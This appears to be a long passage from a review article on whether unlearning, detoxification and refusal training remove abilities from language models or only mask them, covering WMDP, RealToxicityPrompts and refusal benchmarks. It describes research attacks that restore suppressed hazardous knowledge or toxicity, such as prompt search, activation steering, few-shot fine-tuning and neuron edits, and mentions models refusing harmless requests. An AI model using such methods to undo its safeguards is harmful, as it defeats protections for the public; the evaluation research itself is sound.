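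Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU score fell only slightly, but its scores fell sharply in the subjects closest to the hazards. Its virology score fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, about what guessing would give, while its college biology score went only from 65.3% to 64.6%. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that CUT removes too much. It would also fit a gate that detects viruses as a topic but can't distinguish a dangerous question from an introductory one.

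They knew that a model might keep the knowledge but not show it, so they ran two further tests. For the first, they trained a linear probe at every layer to pick the right answer from the model's activations, using half of the biology and cyber questions for training and the other half for testing. The probes did only slightly better than guessing. They inferred that CUT "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially". That inference is too strong, because a failed probe shows only that this kind of probe couldn't find the answers.

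The second test was an automated attack called GCG, which searches for text that makes a model comply when added to a prompt. Li and colleagues tried it on one biology prompt and one cyber prompt, in what they call a qualitative experiment. The original Yi-34B complied in fewer than 50 steps of the search, while the treated model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, or more than seven hours. Two prompts and one attack are weak evidence, and the attack was also poorly suited to the method. According to Łucki and colleagues, noise in a model's activations interferes with standard GCG, so it can fail against a noise-based method even when the model still has the knowledge.

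A third test, in an appendix, did recover the lost performance. Li and colleagues applied CUT to Mistral-7B, the model from which Zephyr-7B was made, and its WMDP cyber score came back after they fine-tuned it on computing text. In their description, this text is the retain set, which covers ordinary subjects such as databases and operating systems, but in the graph's caption it is the forget set. If they used the retain set, the recovery is good evidence that the knowledge had been there all along, but if they used the forget set, the model might have learned the material again.

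Li and colleagues treat this result as a limit on where CUT is useful. They designed it for companies that keep their weights private, and accept that anyone who can download a treated model can undo the treatment. They also warn that relying on WMDP alone may give a false sense of safety, though mainly because a fixed set of questions can't cover every risk.

### A comparison with refusal training

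Łucki and colleagues asked whether unlearning differs in practice from training a model to refuse. They compared three modified versions of Zephyr-7B. The first was the RMU model that Li and colleagues had released. They trained the second with NPO (Negative Preference Optimization), which makes specified answers less probable, and added a retain loss. They trained the third with DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which makes preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones.

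For the DPO copy, a language model wrote about 10,000 four-choice questions from each collection of WMDP text. On hazardous questions, the preferred response was one of 80 stock refusals, such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", and the rejected response was the right answer. On ordinary questions, the right answer was preferred and the refusal was rejected. This copy is close to a known-suppression control, a model that holds the target material but has been trained not to show it. The DPO training teaches the model when to refuse and includes nothing specifically designed to erase knowledge.

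They then scored all three in the usual way, taking the most probable letter as the answer even if the model would have refused when writing freely. Finally, they fine-tuned each copy on ten examples from the retain set, which excludes the hazardous material. The original model scored 64.4% on biology and 58.1% on MMLU.

| Treatment | Biology, default prompting | Biology, after ten examples | Share of lost accuracy regained | MMLU before the ten examples |
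|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% | 57.1% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% | 52.1% |
| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% | 49.7% |

The share regained is the rise in accuracy divided by the earlier fall. For RMU it is

$$\frac{61.6-29.9}{64.4-29.9}=\frac{31.7}{34.5}\approx 92\%.$$

Plain refusal training was the best of the three treatments by the default biology score. Someone who also looked at MMLU would have preferred RMU, which lowered MMLU scores much less. However, the model copy treated with RMU regained the most accuracy after ten examples.

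Ten examples can't have taught the RMU copy the answers. Its score on the 1,273 biology questions rose by 31.7 points, or about 400 more right answers, and the examples came from outside the material those questions cover. The knowledge must have been in the weights already. Łucki and colleagues didn't run a known-removal control, which would give the same ten examples to a model that had never learned the material, but such a model would be very unlikely to improve by nearly as much.

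The low default scores deserve a closer look too. If a model guesses on $N$ four-choice questions, the standard error of its score, roughly the size of a typical swing due to luck, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25\times 0.75}{1273}}\approx 0.012,$$

or 1.2 points. RMU's 29.9% is about four standard errors above 25%, so luck is a poor explanation for it. That doesn't prove there is hidden hazardous knowledge, since a model that knew only ordinary biology could rule out some wrong answers. A model that kept choosing the same letter could also beat 25% if that letter happened to be right more often than the others. But it is wrong to call 29.9% chance.

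The differences between the treatments are less certain. The 2-point gap between RMU and DPO is only slightly larger than its standard error, which is about 1.8 points if the two scores vary independently. Refusal training ranked first on the benchmark, but another set of questions might have reversed the order. The benchmark also couldn't show that refusal training differed in kind from the two unlearning methods.

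Łucki and colleagues also tried several tests that leave out further training, or use it differently. The table gives the biology score for each.

| Test | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompting | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading answers from the activations at each layer (best layer) | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Adding text found by an automated search to the prompt | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
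| Changing the activations while the model runs | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Deleting a small share of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuning on five hazardous examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |

With its activations changed and its weights left as they were, the RMU copy scored 64.7%, slightly above the original model. If RMU had erased the facts, the copy could not have answered this well without a change to its weights.

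The ranking depends heavily on the test. RMU looks best when the test reads answers from the activations, which agrees with the failed probe in the original paper, but worst when the test changes the activations. Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning in NPO, which held up best in four of the five tests. General damage may explain part of that, since NPO also lowered the model's MMLU score by 6 points. When they fine-tuned on 1,000 examples from the retain set, all three copies recovered fully.

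A model can regain accuracy on four-choice questions without becoming useful to an attacker. RMU models usually write gibberish when a prompt mentions hazardous material. Some of the added text that Łucki and colleagues found made the RMU copy fluent again, but the answers it wrote were often wrong and overconfident. The text that recovered the most accuracy didn't necessarily restore fluency. Their experiments therefore show convincingly that RMU left the knowledge in place, but they show much less about how easily someone could get usable instructions from the model.

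### How far prompts alone can go

Łucki and colleagues had full access to the models' weights and activations, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested what someone could recover through prompts alone. They used versions of Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B treated with either RMU or LLMU, a method that trains a model to assign lower probability to the forget set while keeping its outputs on other text close to the original model's. Li and colleagues had already published the RMU version of Zephyr-7B.

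They then reworded or translated the benchmark's questions, or put five answered questions on an unrelated subject before each one. Separately, they fine-tuned the treated models on general web text. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions.

| Model and method | Before treatment | Treated, default prompting | Treated, best prompt | Treated, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 66.3% | 18.5% | 25.4% | 66.2% |
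| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 66.3% | 14.6% | 29.3% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, LLMU | 71.0% | 3.0% | 37.4% | 72.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 71.0% | 10.8% | 21.3% | 72.0% |

The default scores are below 25% because Doshi and Stickland counted a failure to answer as a wrong answer. Łucki and colleagues also tested the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B, but scored it at 29.9% because they took the most probable letter as its answer, regardless of what the model would have written.

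A starting accuracy below chance also makes the effect of the prompts look larger than it was. Doshi and Stickland report that simple changes to a prompt can raise accuracy more than tenfold, and for LLMU on Llama-3-8B it rose from 3.0% to 37.4%. But the largest proportional rise in the study, on the cyber questions, was from 1.0% to 17.8%, which is still worse than guessing. The higher figures are also the best results from many prompts, and this selection tends to exaggerate the effect.

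Accuracy on the questions a model answered is more informative than overall accuracy. Under default prompting, the LLMU version of Zephyr-7B answered only about 27% of the biology questions, but got 69% of those right, about the same as the original model. It was mostly failing to answer, though the questions it answered may have been easier. The RMU version answered about 37% and got 39% of those right. With the best prompt it answered about 91%, but only 32% of its answers were correct. The prompt made the RMU model answer more often but did not bring out most of the knowledge it had learned.

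Fine-tuning on web text did restore that access. Doshi and Stickland trained for 1,000 steps, and in a similar experiment with a broader set of biology questions, 100 steps were usually enough. They conclude that both methods teach a model a filter. Their results also show that tests that use only prompts can be misleading. On Zephyr-7B with RMU, their best prompt reached 29.3%, while Łucki and colleagues reached 53.9% by changing only the prompt, which they found with the help of access to the model's internals.

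Other work from the period supports the same conclusion, including a comparison of eight unlearning methods on WMDP and Deeb and Roger's experiment with further training.

### How papers read the score now

Researchers still use accuracy on WMDP to measure forgetting. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) state that a score closer to 25% means stronger unlearning. Their two new methods both score 26% on biology, which they count as an improvement over 27% for NPO and 29% for RMU. With 1,273 questions, a gap of 1 point could easily be chance, and even 3 points is less than two standard errors. Differences between training runs add more uncertainty. Doshi and Stickland found that results for RMU and LLMU varied considerably between saved versions of a model, even with the same settings.

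The paper reads the score this way even though its main argument is that common measures of unlearning show false success. On TOFU, a benchmark of fictitious authors, it finds that a model treated with NPO often gives the answer it was meant to forget in other words and still scores well. The paper therefore uses a second language model to judge responses on TOFU, but its forgetting score for WMDP is still accuracy.

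*Unlearners Can Lie*, from 2026, uses the WMDP score to detect knowledge that models suppress only in conversation. It finds that some models trained to say "I don't know" about hazardous biology refuse in conversation but still choose the right letters on the four-choice questions, and it correctly concludes that these models have only masked their knowledge. RMU also lowers the four-choice score, and the paper describes it as having "successfully erased the target knowledge", although it cites Łucki and colleagues. The score can't detect knowledge that a model suppresses on the benchmark as well as in conversation.

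*Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) likewise evaluates models by their accuracy on WMDP and MMLU. *ICCU*, from the same month, describes WMDP more carefully, as a measure of whether a model can be prevented from disclosing dangerous information. A drop in accuracy to near 25% supports the narrower claim that disclosure was prevented, at least for the questions as asked.

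## What did falling toxicity scores show?

Answers to four-choice questions are either right or wrong, but toxicity scores are produced by another model, which can misclassify text. Even when a low score is accurate, the model that wrote the text may still be just as capable of writing abuse. Researchers have found both problems on RealToxicityPrompts.

### How the test works

Gehman and colleagues took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They scored them with Perspective API and picked 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, so abusive sentences are far more common in the test than on the web. A model is given the first half of each sentence and writes up to 20 tokens to complete it.

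The API is a neural network trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. A text that scores 0.7 is more likely to be toxic than one that scores 0.5, but not necessarily more abusive. The API works best on whole comments, and a 20-token limit can cut a longer word down to "ass", which the API may score as toxic.

Gehman and colleagues tried several ways of lowering GPT-2's toxicity scores. The lowest came from PPLM, which uses a small toxicity classifier to adjust the model's activations as it generates text and leaves the weights unchanged. After toxic prompts, PPLM cut toxicity probability (the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation) from 0.88 to 0.49. Further training on non-toxic text, which does change the weights, cut it only to 0.59. PPLM was so slow that they sampled 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25. Fewer samples give a lower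 score, so the comparison overstates PPLM's advantage, but its score still fell substantially without any change to the weights.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, made a more telling comparison with a model of 1.4 billion parameters. They trained one version from scratch on only the 22% of training documents that scored 0.05 or below for toxicity. This comes close to a retrained reference for toxicity, though the classifier must have missed some abuse. Another version added an output filter to the ordinary model. The model wrote up to four continuations, and the filter returned the first that a separate classifier rated harmless, or the least toxic if none passed.

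| Model | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Trained from scratch on filtered text | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Ordinary model with output filter | 0.31 | 0.05 |

The filtered model scores better than the model trained on far less abusive text, but switching off the filter would restore the original model.

### When the score misjudges the text

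By combining these methods, Welbl and colleagues reduced toxicity probability to 0.08 after toxic prompts and 0.01 after non-toxic ones. They then had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations from each version of the model. The human ratings fell roughly in line with the automatic scores, so the text itself had become less toxic.

As the treatment got stronger, people judged a smaller share of the continuations that still scored above 0.75 to be toxic, until most of those high scores were false alarms. For the model trained on the most heavily filtered text, 30.2% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

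As a model produces less toxic text, a larger share of the texts a classifier flags are harmless. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 2,000 of 10,000 continuations are toxic, it flags 1,800 of those and 80 harmless ones, so about 4% of its flags are wrong. If treatment leaves only 50 toxic continuations, it flags 45 of those and about 100 harmless ones, so about 69% of its flags are wrong. A method that lowers the score further may mostly be teaching the model to avoid harmless text that the classifier mistakes for toxic.

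*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) measured what models lose in this way by applying several detoxification methods to GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) and computing its perplexity on harmless tweets. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. One of the methods, PPLM, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned a minority identity, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

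Dialect made an even bigger difference. Before treatment, the model's perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African-American English as on White-aligned versions of the same tweets. With GeDi, a method that uses a second, smaller model to steer the first, the ratio rose to almost 400 at the strongest setting. Crowdworkers who compared the models' writing with that of the original GPT-2 found that every detoxified model strayed from the topic more often when the prompt was in African-American English.

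Xu and colleagues trace the damage to the labelled comments that all these methods use. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse, and a lot of real abuse is aimed at minorities, so their names appear in toxic comments. A model trained to avoid text labelled toxic learns to avoid both the dialect and the names.

The classifier that does the scoring has the same bias. When Welbl and colleagues prompted their most heavily filtered model with tweets, its toxicity probability was 0.22 after African-American English and 0.14 after White-aligned English. Human raters found almost no toxicity after either, with average ratings of 0.02 and 0.04, and the difference was well within the margin of error. The classifier also misreads German as more toxic, according to *Toxic Bias* by Nogara, Pierri and colleagues.

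A toxicity score can fall partly because a model has actually lost a harmless ability, such as following a dialect. The model may still be able to write abuse.

### How DPO made GPT-2 less toxic

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked inside a model whose score had fallen. They trained GPT-2 medium with DPO, the method that Łucki and colleagues used to teach a model to refuse hazard questions. The training data were pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences, one ordinary and one toxic. For a prompt $w$ with harmless continuation $y_+$ and toxic continuation $y_-$, the loss is

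$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+\mid w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_-\mid w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid w)}\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the original model, $\beta$ sets how strongly differences count, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the model favours the harmless continuation more than the original did. It depends only on output probabilities, so it gives the model no particular reason to lose what it needs to write the toxic one.

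The model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts chosen because they draw extremely toxic text from language models. The quality of its ordinary writing barely changed.

To see how, it helps to know what a neuron does in this model. Each of the 24 layers has 4,096 neurons, and each neuron has two lists of weights. Its key $k_i$ determines when it fires, and its value $v_i$ determines what it adds to the model's activations when it does. If $x$ is the list of activations that reaches the neurons, a layer's neurons together add

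$$\sum_i g(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i .$$

Here $x\cdot k_i$ multiplies each activation by the matching weight in the key and adds the results. The function $g$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into zero or something just below it.

Lee and colleagues first looked for neurons that promote toxic words. They trained a probe on more than 500,000 labelled comments to find a direction in the model's activations associated with toxicity, then searched for value vectors that pointed in a similar direction. Several of these vectors raise the probability of swearwords, slurs or insults. When the researchers subtracted just one of them from the original model's final activations, the model's toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.305.

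After DPO, those values were still there. The researchers compared weights before and after training by cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction. Every parameter had a similarity above 0.99, including the keys and values of the toxic neurons. What had changed was how strongly the toxic neurons fired.

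An invented model with only two activations shows how tiny changes elsewhere can do this. Suppose a toxic neuron has the key $(1,-1)$ and a prompt produces the activations $(3,2)$. Then $x\cdot k=1$, and the neuron adds $g(1)\approx 0.84$ times its toxic value. Now suppose 100 neurons in earlier layers are inactive on this prompt, which means that each has a slightly negative output, say $-0.1$. DPO adds $(0.05,-0.04)$ to the value of each. Together, they shift the activations by

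$$100\times(-0.1)\times(0.05,-0.04)=(-0.5,\,0.4).$$

The toxic neuron now receives $(2.5,2.4)$, so $x\cdot k$ drops to 0.1 and its output to about 0.05. Its weights haven't changed, but it hardly fires.

Lee and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2. To their surprise, most value vectors in the layers just before a toxic neuron had moved in the opposite direction to the shift in the activations. This happened because inactive neurons had negative outputs, and multiplying a vector by a negative number reverses its direction. Because DPO had spread the change over many neurons, no single weight had to move far.

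They then tried to undo the training with a small edit. They picked seven toxic neurons, out of about 98,000 in the model, and multiplied their keys by 10. In the invented example, the key becomes $(10,-10)$, so $x\cdot k$ returns to 1 and the output returns to 0.84.

| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 |
| After DPO, with seven keys multiplied by 10 | 0.458 | 23.30 |

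Lee and colleagues describe the edit as enlarging the region of activations in which a toxic neuron fires. But multiplying a key by 10 can't turn a negative $x\cdot k$ positive, so it can only amplify a neuron that still fires a little. The near-perfect match with the original score therefore depends on the choice of multiplier and doesn't mean that the edit reversed DPO exactly. Still, scaling seven keys adds no toxic vocabulary, so if DPO had erased the values that promote toxic words, the edit would not have brought those words back.

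### What a later study corrected

Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO works by steering the model's activations around its toxic neurons. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, tested that explanation on four models. In each original model, they set only the 256 most toxic neurons to the average activations those neurons had after DPO. If lower activation in these neurons were the main cause of DPO's effect, this should have reduced toxicity nearly as much as DPO did.

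| Model | Original toxicity | After DPO | Toxic neurons changed | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |

For GPT-2, the share is $(0.545-0.465)/(0.545-0.210)\approx 24\%$. So even in the model that Lee and colleagues studied, most of the effect came from somewhere else.

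The drop in toxicity came from small shifts across all the neurons. DPO tended to turn down neurons whose values point towards toxicity and turn up those whose values point away from it, including many neurons whose outputs were slightly negative to begin with. A little over half of the neurons ended up adding less toxicity than before, and the rest added more. Yang and colleagues copied the new activations of the neurons that had helped into the original models. This lowered toxicity further than DPO did in two of the models, and nearly as far in the other two. They had picked those neurons because they helped, so the result is less surprising.

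The correction doesn't change the conclusion that matters for benchmarks. In all four models, the neurons' value vectors barely changed during DPO, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 between before and after. The correction does refute the idea that a few toxic neurons account for the fall in toxicity scores. The seven-key edit is still valid as an experiment, since amplifying a neuron can make a model toxic whether or not quieting that neuron was what made it less toxic.

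Yang and colleagues also lowered toxicity without any training. While the model was running, they changed the activations of about 55% of its neurons by 1% each, in the direction that reduces toxicity. This gave the same toxicity score as DPO on Llama (0.241) and lower scores than DPO on the other three models, though the models continued Wikipedia sentences somewhat less accurately. None of the weights changed, so a model can score as low on toxicity as one trained with DPO without losing anything stored in its weights.

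They infer that harmful abilities are "merely thinly masked" after DPO, and that small disruptions anywhere in a model might bring them back. The first claim fits both papers well. The second is a prediction based on DPO making small changes throughout the model, and their experiments on lowering toxicity don't test it.

### A method that aims at erasure

If DPO leaves toxic abilities in place because its loss depends only on outputs, one response is to train on the activations as well. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, propose a method called REPO that does this. It uses the same kind of paired continuations as DPO. A small classifier reads the model's activations at each token and learns to tell whether the token comes from a toxic or a harmless continuation, while the model learns to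 make the two impossible to tell apart. The model minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}-(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dom}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dom}}$ is the classifier's error, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ penalises any change in the model's predictions on harmless text, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. The minus sign means that the model does better when the classifier does worse. If toxic and harmless continuations produce the same activations at the last layer, they must also produce the same predictions for the next token.

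The researchers compared REPO with four older methods, then tried to bring the toxicity back in three ways. They fine-tuned each model on ten toxic examples. They searched for a prompt prefix that would make the treated model's activations resemble the original's, a stronger version of the GCG attack. They also calculated the average difference between the treated and original models' activations on toxic text, and removed that component while the model ran. The table gives toxicity scores on RealToxicityPrompts for GPT-2 medium, which scored 0.513 before treatment. Circuit Breakers, like RMU, disturbs a model's activations on harmful text.

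| Method | Before attack | After ten toxic examples | With added text | With the average difference removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPO | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.208 | 0.308 |
| DPO | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.660 | 0.315 |
| NPO | 0.230 | 0.377 | 0.347 | 0.335 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.332 | 0.678 | 0.393 | 0.335 |
| RMU | 0.363 | 0.463 | 0.389 | 0.525 |

Before the attacks, the toxicity scores for REPO and DPO differ by only 0.018, so a benchmark without attacks would rate them nearly the same. With added text, DPO's score rises above that of the untreated model, while REPO's hardly changes. This is good evidence that REPO changes the model in a way that DPO doesn't.

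REPO's results do not show erasure. Removing the average difference in activations raised REPO's toxicity by 0.102, slightly more than DPO's rise of 0.091, and left the two with almost the same toxicity. The rise to 0.294 after ten toxic examples is harder to interpret, because those examples could also teach toxic writing to a model that had never learned it. A control known to lack the behaviour, such as a model trained from scratch on heavily filtered text, would show how much of that rise comes from the examples themselves. REPO's classifier also uses only the last layer, so the loss does not directly require earlier layers to lose the information.

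The results were better on a larger model, Gemma-2B. REPO scored 0.215 before the attacks and at most 0.257 after them. DPO's score also rose fairly little, from 0.244 to 0.304 at worst, so how fragile DPO looks depends a good deal on the model.

### The end of the Perspective API

The classifier behind most of these scores will shut down after 31 December 2026, according to the *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* from Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it. Jigsaw says demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen, and it offers no direct help with moving to another one.

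Comparisons over time were already unreliable because Jigsaw retrained the Perspective API without always announcing it. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts sentences in February 2023. The number of prompts rated toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, though the text was the same. About 5,000 of the 25,000 sentences originally in the most toxic quarter of the scale were still there. The expected maximum toxicity of one recent detoxification method had fallen from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of publication.

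The retraining also changed how models ranked. HELM, a public benchmark that adds new models over time, had kept the toxicity scores it calculated when it added each one. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored its saved outputs, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place out of 37. They advise researchers to publish their models' outputs with the date of scoring, and to use the same version of the API to score all the outputs they compare.

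From January 2027, nobody will be able to follow that last piece of advice with Perspective. Comparisons within one paper will remain valid if the researchers scored all the text at about the same time, so the fall from 0.453 to 0.208 in GPT-2 is still valid. But researchers won't be able to get a Perspective score for a new method to compare with the old 0.208. They will have to score old and new outputs with a different classifier, which is possible only if somebody saved the old outputs.

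A different classifier can also change how large an improvement looks. Lee and colleagues scored GPT-2 medium's responses to 1,199 prompts with Perspective. Yang and colleagues used the same prompts but scored the responses with Detoxify, an openly available classifier. Measured toxicity fell by 0.245 after DPO in Lee's paper, from 0.453 to 0.208, and by 0.335 in Yang's, from 0.545 to 0.210. Each group trained its own DPO model and generated its own text, so it's unclear from the published scores how much of the gap comes from the classifier.

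## What does a high refusal rate show?

People rarely claim that refusal training removes anything, but some mistake a high refusal rate for a sign that the model can't do what it declines to do. This mistake is easy to make when refusal training also gets the lowest score on hazard questions, as it did on WMDP biology.

A refusal is evidence that a model tends to decline such requests, but almost no evidence about whether it could fulfil them. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent but explains how to make a pesticide needs some knowledge of the subject to tell the two requests apart. It needn't know much, since people can decline to help build a bomb without knowing how to build one. Refusal is therefore to be expected both from a model that knows everything the request asks for and from one that knows very little of it.

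Recognising harm and declining to help are also separate inside a model. In an experiment reported in *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers interrupted a model's responses partway through with the markers that normally open its turn, then read the activations there. These activations clearly distinguished harmful responses from harmless ones, and the difference became clearer as the responses got longer. A model can therefore be well into a harmful answer while its activations still distinguish it from a harmless one.

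### How researchers count refusals

Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) developed a method for restoring refusals in models that have lost them. They searched responses for stock phrases and also had judge models rate the responses, so their results show where the two measurements disagree. Their list of 22 phrases includes "I cannot" and "I apologize", but also the single words "sorry", "illegal" and "harmful".

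Phrase matching overcounts refusals when a model apologises and then gives the harmful answer. One mathematics model did this when Chawla and colleagues steered only the first six tokens of its responses. Phrase matching undercounts refusals when a model declines in words that aren't on the list. In one of Chawla and colleagues' experiments, phrase matching counted 7.1% of responses to a set of harmful requests as refusals, while the judge rated 99.6% of the same responses safe.

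Judges have a different problem, which is that they rate gibberish as safe. Phrase matching counted refusals to 16.9% of 687 harmful requests for Llama-3.1-8B without any safety training, but the judge rated 51.7% of the model's responses safe. Chawla and colleagues attribute the gap to incoherent and repetitive text. Gibberish is harmless, so the rating is correct, but the resulting score makes a model that often writes incoherently look like one that often refuses.

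*SORRY-Bench* (2024) measures how closely several methods of counting refusals agree with human annotators, on a scale where random guessing scores about 0%. Phrase matching scored 37.4%, and two general-purpose safety classifiers scored about the same. Judge models fine-tuned on human ratings of responses to the benchmark's own requests scored over 80%. Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, scored 1.1%, because a model can give dangerous advice in polite language.

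In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) had two judge models classify the responses of 21 openly available models. The judges' figures for how often each model refused harmless requests had a correlation of 0.990, but their figures for how often each model gave harmful help had a correlation of only 0.356. For Llama-3.1-8B, one judge put the rate of harmful help at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. The judges disagreed mostly about partial help and answers with disclaimers. Refusal is evidently easier to judge than harm, which may be part of the refusal rate's appeal.

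### Where in a response refusal training acts

Refusals tend to begin with the same few phrases. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 96.1% of its responses began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

They then made the version of the model with no safety training begin each response with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. For another model, Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Neither model's weights had changed, so neither model had lost any ability. A model that starts to refuse will usually carry on refusing, because such sentences continue that way in ordinary text.

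This gives training a shortcut, since it only has to make the opening words of a refusal more probable. To see whether developers' training had taken it, Qi and colleagues gave the trained and untrained versions of each model the same harmful answers and compared their predictions at every token. They measured the difference by KL divergence,

$$D_k=\sum_{v}p_k(v)\,\ln\frac{p_k(v)}{q_k(v)},$$

where $p_k(v)$ is the probability that the trained model gives to token $v$ at position $k$, and $q_k(v)$ is the untrained model's. It is zero when the two models make the same prediction.

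Suppose there are only two possible first tokens, "Sure" and "Sorry". The untrained model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the trained model 0.05 and 0.95. Then

$$D_1=0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.8}+0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.2}\approx 1.34.$$

If, later in the answer, the model without safety training gives two tokens probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, and the safety-trained model gives them 0.62 and 0.38, the divergence there is about 0.001. Qi and colleagues found that the divergence in both the Llama and Gemma models was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. So once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model's predictions were close to those of the model without safety training.

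Two things may explain why safety training mainly changes how a model begins its answers. First, people who write example refusals refuse from the first word, and hardly anyone writes an answer that begins to help and then stops. Second, when training rewards a model for its own responses, the model soon opens with a refusal nearly every time, so it rarely gets far enough into a harmful answer to be penalised for one.

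A third reason, from later work, applies even when the training data contain whole refusals. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that the later tokens of a refusal teach the model little because the earlier ones make them easy to predict. The training loss for a token with probability $p$ is $-\ln p$. If "Sorry" starts with a probability of 0.05, its loss is 3.0, but a later token that already has a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.01. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) likewise traces the pattern to a training signal that is concentrated on early tokens and fades after them.

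Chawla and colleagues made a model refuse far more harmful requests without changing its weights. They took Llama-3.1-8B without safety training and blended a safety-trained model's predictions into its own for the first three tokens, using a small judge model to pick the safest of three candidate responses. Refusals on one set of harmful requests, counted by phrase matching, rose from 17.5% to 92.7%. Phrase matching tends to overstate the effect of a method that works on opening words, but in a similar experiment with six blended tokens, a judge rated 98.3% of the responses safe.

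Researchers have found many ways to get refusal-trained models to comply. Several of these methods leave the weights unchanged, so they must rely on abilities the model already had.

Training can suppress an unsafe response beyond its opening tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents the training examples in stages and measures how far training suppresses each token of an unsafe response. Average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens was 9.0, compared with 3.3 under ordinary DPO. That should make the refusals harder to undo. But the method still measures how likely the model is to produce the text, and a model can assign a very low probability to text it is able to write.

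*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, and its method uses that shallowness by training the model to write an assessment of the request and a decision before it responds. The trained and untrained models differ most around the decision, and their predictions gradually converge after it. The training therefore changes whether the model answers, but seems to leave what it would write largely unchanged.

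### Refusing the right requests

A refusal rate can also mislead as a measure of tendency, because a model may refuse harmless requests just as often. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, tested this on 19 models in May 2026, most of them the leading models of the time. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts about protein design. Each set asks for help with the same kind of task, such as designing a molecule that binds to a given protein, and only the protein's source changes:

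- a human protein with no known security concern
- a protein from a dangerous or high-priority pathogen, such as tuberculosis
- a toxin, or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled pathogens (the "dual-use" prompts)

Each model answered every prompt five times, and three judge models voted on whether it had refused. A separate set of 15 prompts contained outright requests for help with something harmful. None had a defensive or medical purpose, so any well-trained model should refuse them.

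To measure how well a model separates dangerous requests from legitimate ones, Weidener and colleagues use Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing:

$$J=\text{refusal rate on dangerous prompts}-\text{refusal rate on legitimate prompts}.$$

J is 1 for a model that refuses every dangerous prompt and no legitimate one. It is 0 for a model that refuses both equally often, including one that refuses everything or nothing. Grok 4.20 refused 81.7% of the dual-use prompts and 3.0% of those about harmless human proteins, so its J is $0.817-0.030=0.787$.

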